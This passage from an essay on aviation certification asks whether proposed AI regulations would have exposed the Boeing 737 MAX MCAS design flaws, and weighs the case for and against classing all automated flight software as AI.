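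Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because engineers can't say what a given part of a network is for. Paul and colleagues list the ways the network could cause harm, then require a safeguard against each, either in the component or later in the chain. For instance, the flight management computer must announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for 10 cycles in a row. The researchers concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a real-world system.

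That safeguard has a weakness also seen in the frozen vanes on Lufthansa Flight 1829. If all three networks learned from the same pictures, they could all be wrong at night in the same way, and their estimates would agree. Designing and training the networks differently, much as Airbus uses different computers, could partly remedy this. The announcement also does little good by itself in the version without a human supervisor.

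### MCAS under the new requirements

Suppose today's proposals had applied while Boeing was developing MCAS, and regulators had classed it as AI. The table gives a judgment on whether each requirement would have exposed the design's two main weaknesses.

| Requirement | Reliance on one sensor | Assumptions about pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Declared operating conditions | Partly | Partly |
| Data quality | Only if it covered live sensor readings | No |
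| Evidence for abnormal conditions | Probably | Only if the tests included the other alarms |
| Human oversight | No | Probably |
| Information for users | No | Partly |
| Monitoring in service | Not before the first crash | Not before the first crash |
| Early disclosure and direct FAA involvement | Probably | Possibly |

A declaration of MCAS's operating conditions would have included the sensor readings it could accept. Paul and colleagues give each network an input filter that rejects anything unlike its training data. A similar filter on MCAS would have rejected the angle-of-attack reading of 74.5 degrees on Ethiopian 302. It might well have accepted the 18 degrees on Lion Air 610, because that is a believable angle for an airplane near a stall. Only a comparison with the other sensor or with the airplane's motion would have shown that the reading was false.

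The declaration would have been more useful in March 2016, when Boeing changed MCAS's operating conditions by extending it to low speeds. If Boeing had needed approval for a new declaration, the FAA official who agreed to take MCAS out of the manuals could have seen that it no longer operated only in extreme maneuvers.

The data requirements would have achieved the least, because they mostly concern training data and MCAS had none. For systems without training, the AI Act's data rules cover only the data used in testing. A strict regulator might have used those rules to object that Boeing's simulator tests left out the stick shaker and the conflicting instrument readings, but a lenient one could have noted that MCAS involved no machine learning and raised no objection.

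EASA suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". A false reading from one vane is an abnormal condition, so the question should have raised the issue of MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. But Boeing could have replied that one sensor was just enough to meet the target for a major failure condition. EASA scales its demands to the risk, so its AI review would have started from the same mistaken classification unless somebody challenged it.

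The question most likely to have led to a challenge is whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". Boeing did not apply the existing rule on cockpit equipment to MCAS, but a requirement for human oversight of AI would have applied precisely because MCAS acted without the pilots. Leaving MCAS out of the manuals would also have been hard to reconcile with that requirement.

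Even so, Boeing could have cited FAA guidance to argue that pilots would react within four seconds. The requirement would have worked only if the regulator had insisted on testing ordinary airline crews who weren't told what to expect, with all the alarms sounding. Knowing about MCAS might have helped the Lion Air crew, but the Ethiopian crew had received the FAA's directive and still lost control.

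With the Overarching Properties, the fault can be described more precisely as a failure of Intent, because nobody wanted a single broken vane to make the system keep pushing the nose down. MCAS had Correctness, at least on the accident flights, because it did what Boeing had specified. Innocuity would not have caught the repeated commands, since they were part of the specified behavior. Paul and colleagues define foreseeable conditions to include all known abnormal ones, so an honest argument for Intent would have had to address a false reading. But that argument depends on people's judgment, and Boeing's engineers considered a faulty reading in 2016 and decided that the design could stay as it was.

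Direct FAA involvement might have made the greatest difference, because specialists from outside Boeing would have questioned the design. But the FAA's plan relies on manufacturers to disclose their use of AI. Boeing would have had the same reason to call MCAS ordinary software as it had to call it an addition to speed trim, and "ordinary software" would have been easier to defend.

### The case for a broad label

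The best argument for classing these systems as AI is that manufacturers could no longer avoid scrutiny by choosing a modest description. If the law treated any software that acts on sensor data by itself as AI, it would not matter whether MCAS was described as new, as an extension of speed trim or as copied from a tanker. The regulator would hear about it early and ask what the pilots were supposed to do.

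A broad label would also treat learned and hand-written versions of the same function alike. A learned MCAS would be just as dangerous as a hand-written one that moved the tail in the same way. With a narrow label, a company might choose hand-written rules just to avoid the AI process, even if a learned function would work better. EASA's 2023 definition is broad enough to prevent this.

### The case against it

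A definition of AI that covered MCAS would also cover Airbus normal law, every autopilot and probably the cabin temperature controller. If the few FAA engineers who oversee Boeing's certification unit had to give special attention to every automatic function on an airliner, they would have less time for the few that could cause a crash, and MCAS might have been only one of many functions they had to review.

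Many AI requirements would add paperwork with no benefit, because they address problems that hand-written rules do not have. Engineers can already trace MCAS's numbers to design requirements and read its logic in full. Confirming that MCAS had no training data would not have revealed its reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane.

A broad AI label could delay safety improvements. The sensor comparison in the 2020 redesign and the vane monitors that came with the MAX 10 both act automatically on sensor data. If the FAA applied its low-risk-first policy to everything called AI, these protections would have to come after lower-risk functions like the cruising altitude calculator.

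At the panel that Evans describes, Ford argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, however they build it. That is a good reason to base scrutiny on how much a function can do to the airplane. A law need not mention AI to require manufacturers to disclose any system that moves the controls without a command, as US law has done since 2020. The case against the broad label is therefore stronger than the case for it, since the label's main benefits are available without it. A narrow label for learned functions is easier to justify, because a network can pass every test in DO-178C while its weights remain unexplained.
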